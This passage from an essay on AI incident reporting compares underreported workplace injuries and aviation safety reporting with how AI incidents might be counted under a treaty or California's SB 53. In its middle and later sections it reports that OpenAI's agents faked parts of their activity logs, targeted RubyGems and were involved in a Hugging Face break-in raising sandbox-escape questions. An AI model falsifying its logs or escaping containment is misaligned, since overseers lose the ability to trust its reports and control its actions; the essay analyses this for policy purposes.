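Researchers have used such records to check the logs of workplace injuries that American employers must keep. Kenneth Rosenman and colleagues compared employers' reports in Michigan with workers' compensation claims and other records for 1999–2001. They found in 2006 that the national injury survey, which relies on those logs, missed 61 per cent of work-related injuries and illnesses. When they used the overlap between lists to estimate the cases that every source had missed, the figure rose to 68 per cent.

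Employers have reasons to keep the number of recorded injuries low. A high number can attract inspectors, affect managers' bonuses and prevent a contractor from winning its next job. Employers can lower the number without a false entry by limiting treatment. They must record a cut that needs stitches, but usually not one that a nurse closes with adhesive strips, which count as first aid. In a 2009 survey by the US Government Accountability Office, more than a third of occupational health practitioners said company officials or workers had pressed them to provide too little treatment, so that an injury would stay off the log or look less serious.

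Some of the gap is innocent, because employers misunderstand the rules and compensation systems use different definitions. But when Tahira Probst and colleagues compared the logs of 38 construction contractors with medical records in 2008, they found more underreporting at companies whose workers rated their attitude to safety as poor. Those companies left 81 per cent of eligible injuries off their logs, against 47 per cent at companies with a good rating.

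Changing the recording rules can have a similar effect. Lee Friedman and Linda Forst estimated in 2007 that rule changes explained 83 per cent of the fall in reported American workplace injuries between 1992 and 2003.

AI companies have even easier ways to keep a count low. They can treat a break-in as part of a test, combine several events into one report, or monitor their models less so that they find fewer incidents. Monitoring costs money, so the cost of disguise, C, is close to zero or even negative for a company that cuts it. Even an honest company's records may be wrong. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs, according to an outside investigation.

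### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting system in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the system in 1976, and it removes names from the reports. The FAA also waives its penalties for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The system received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives more than 8,000 a month.

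Flying became much safer over the same period, so the growth in reports did not mean more danger. That growth also does not show how much the immunity mattered, because air traffic grew and online forms made reporting easier.

Denmark provides a cleaner comparison. Until 2001, air traffic controllers who reported their mistakes could face punishment and press coverage. A new law then made it an offence not to report, but kept reports confidential and protected people who filed them, except in cases such as gross negligence. Danish air traffic control received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, though flying had not become 65 times more dangerous. The injury logs and the Danish reports suggest that a count depends heavily on what happens to the people who report. An AI treaty that penalised countries for high incident counts would probably get lower counts, whether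 or not AI became safer.

### Counts and catastrophes

Even if no one manipulated the count, it would be late. OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems in May 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, so a count of May's incidents compiled in June would have left it out. A treaty body could revise its totals, as governments revise their emissions inventories, but by then another model would probably be in use.

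Counts also fluctuate by chance. If a country's companies cause an average of 16 independent incidents a year and the treaty allows 20, the country will exceed the limit about one year in eight without any change in its conduct. The treaty would also need a rule for deciding which country an incident counts against when a German company uses an American model and harms someone in Kenya.

The most serious weakness is that small incidents may be poor predictors of large ones. On 20 April 2010, executives visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico and praised its crew for seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work. That evening the well blew out and 11 workers died. The injury count mostly measured falls and crushed fingers, which have different causes from blowouts.

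Four months earlier, another of the owner's rigs had narrowly avoided a blowout in the North Sea, but the owner had not properly passed on the lessons to the Deepwater Horizon's crew. A detailed report of that near miss would have been more useful than seven years of good statistics.

Some AI catastrophes might have no such precursor. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon could cause enormous harm the first time. A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence that the risk is low, because ten years without one are statistically compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with a risk as high as 26 per cent a year. Evaluations can at least look for a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

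### Using reports to learn

Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders still needed to know shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, and how quickly OpenAI noticed. A count of incidents includes none of this information, and the four items in an SB 53 report might not include it either.

They would therefore require reports of events that reveal something new about a model's abilities or a company's security, even if nobody was harmed. Regulators could demand more detail and investigate. To reduce the burden on companies, they could allow more time to report less urgent events and let companies submit some information anonymously or in aggregate. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues likewise see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and argue that California must make sure the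 government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Greater openness has drawbacks. A detailed report of a new hacking method could help other attackers. Arnold and Llerena note that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Immunity could also protect a careless developer, so the aviation systems limit it.

An international agreement could borrow the Danish approach by penalising concealment and setting no limit on the number of incidents. Inspectors could then compare companies' reports with incidents that outsiders discover, such as the activity on RubyGems. A company would not be penalised for reporting 30 incidents, but it would have to explain any unreported ones that researchers found.
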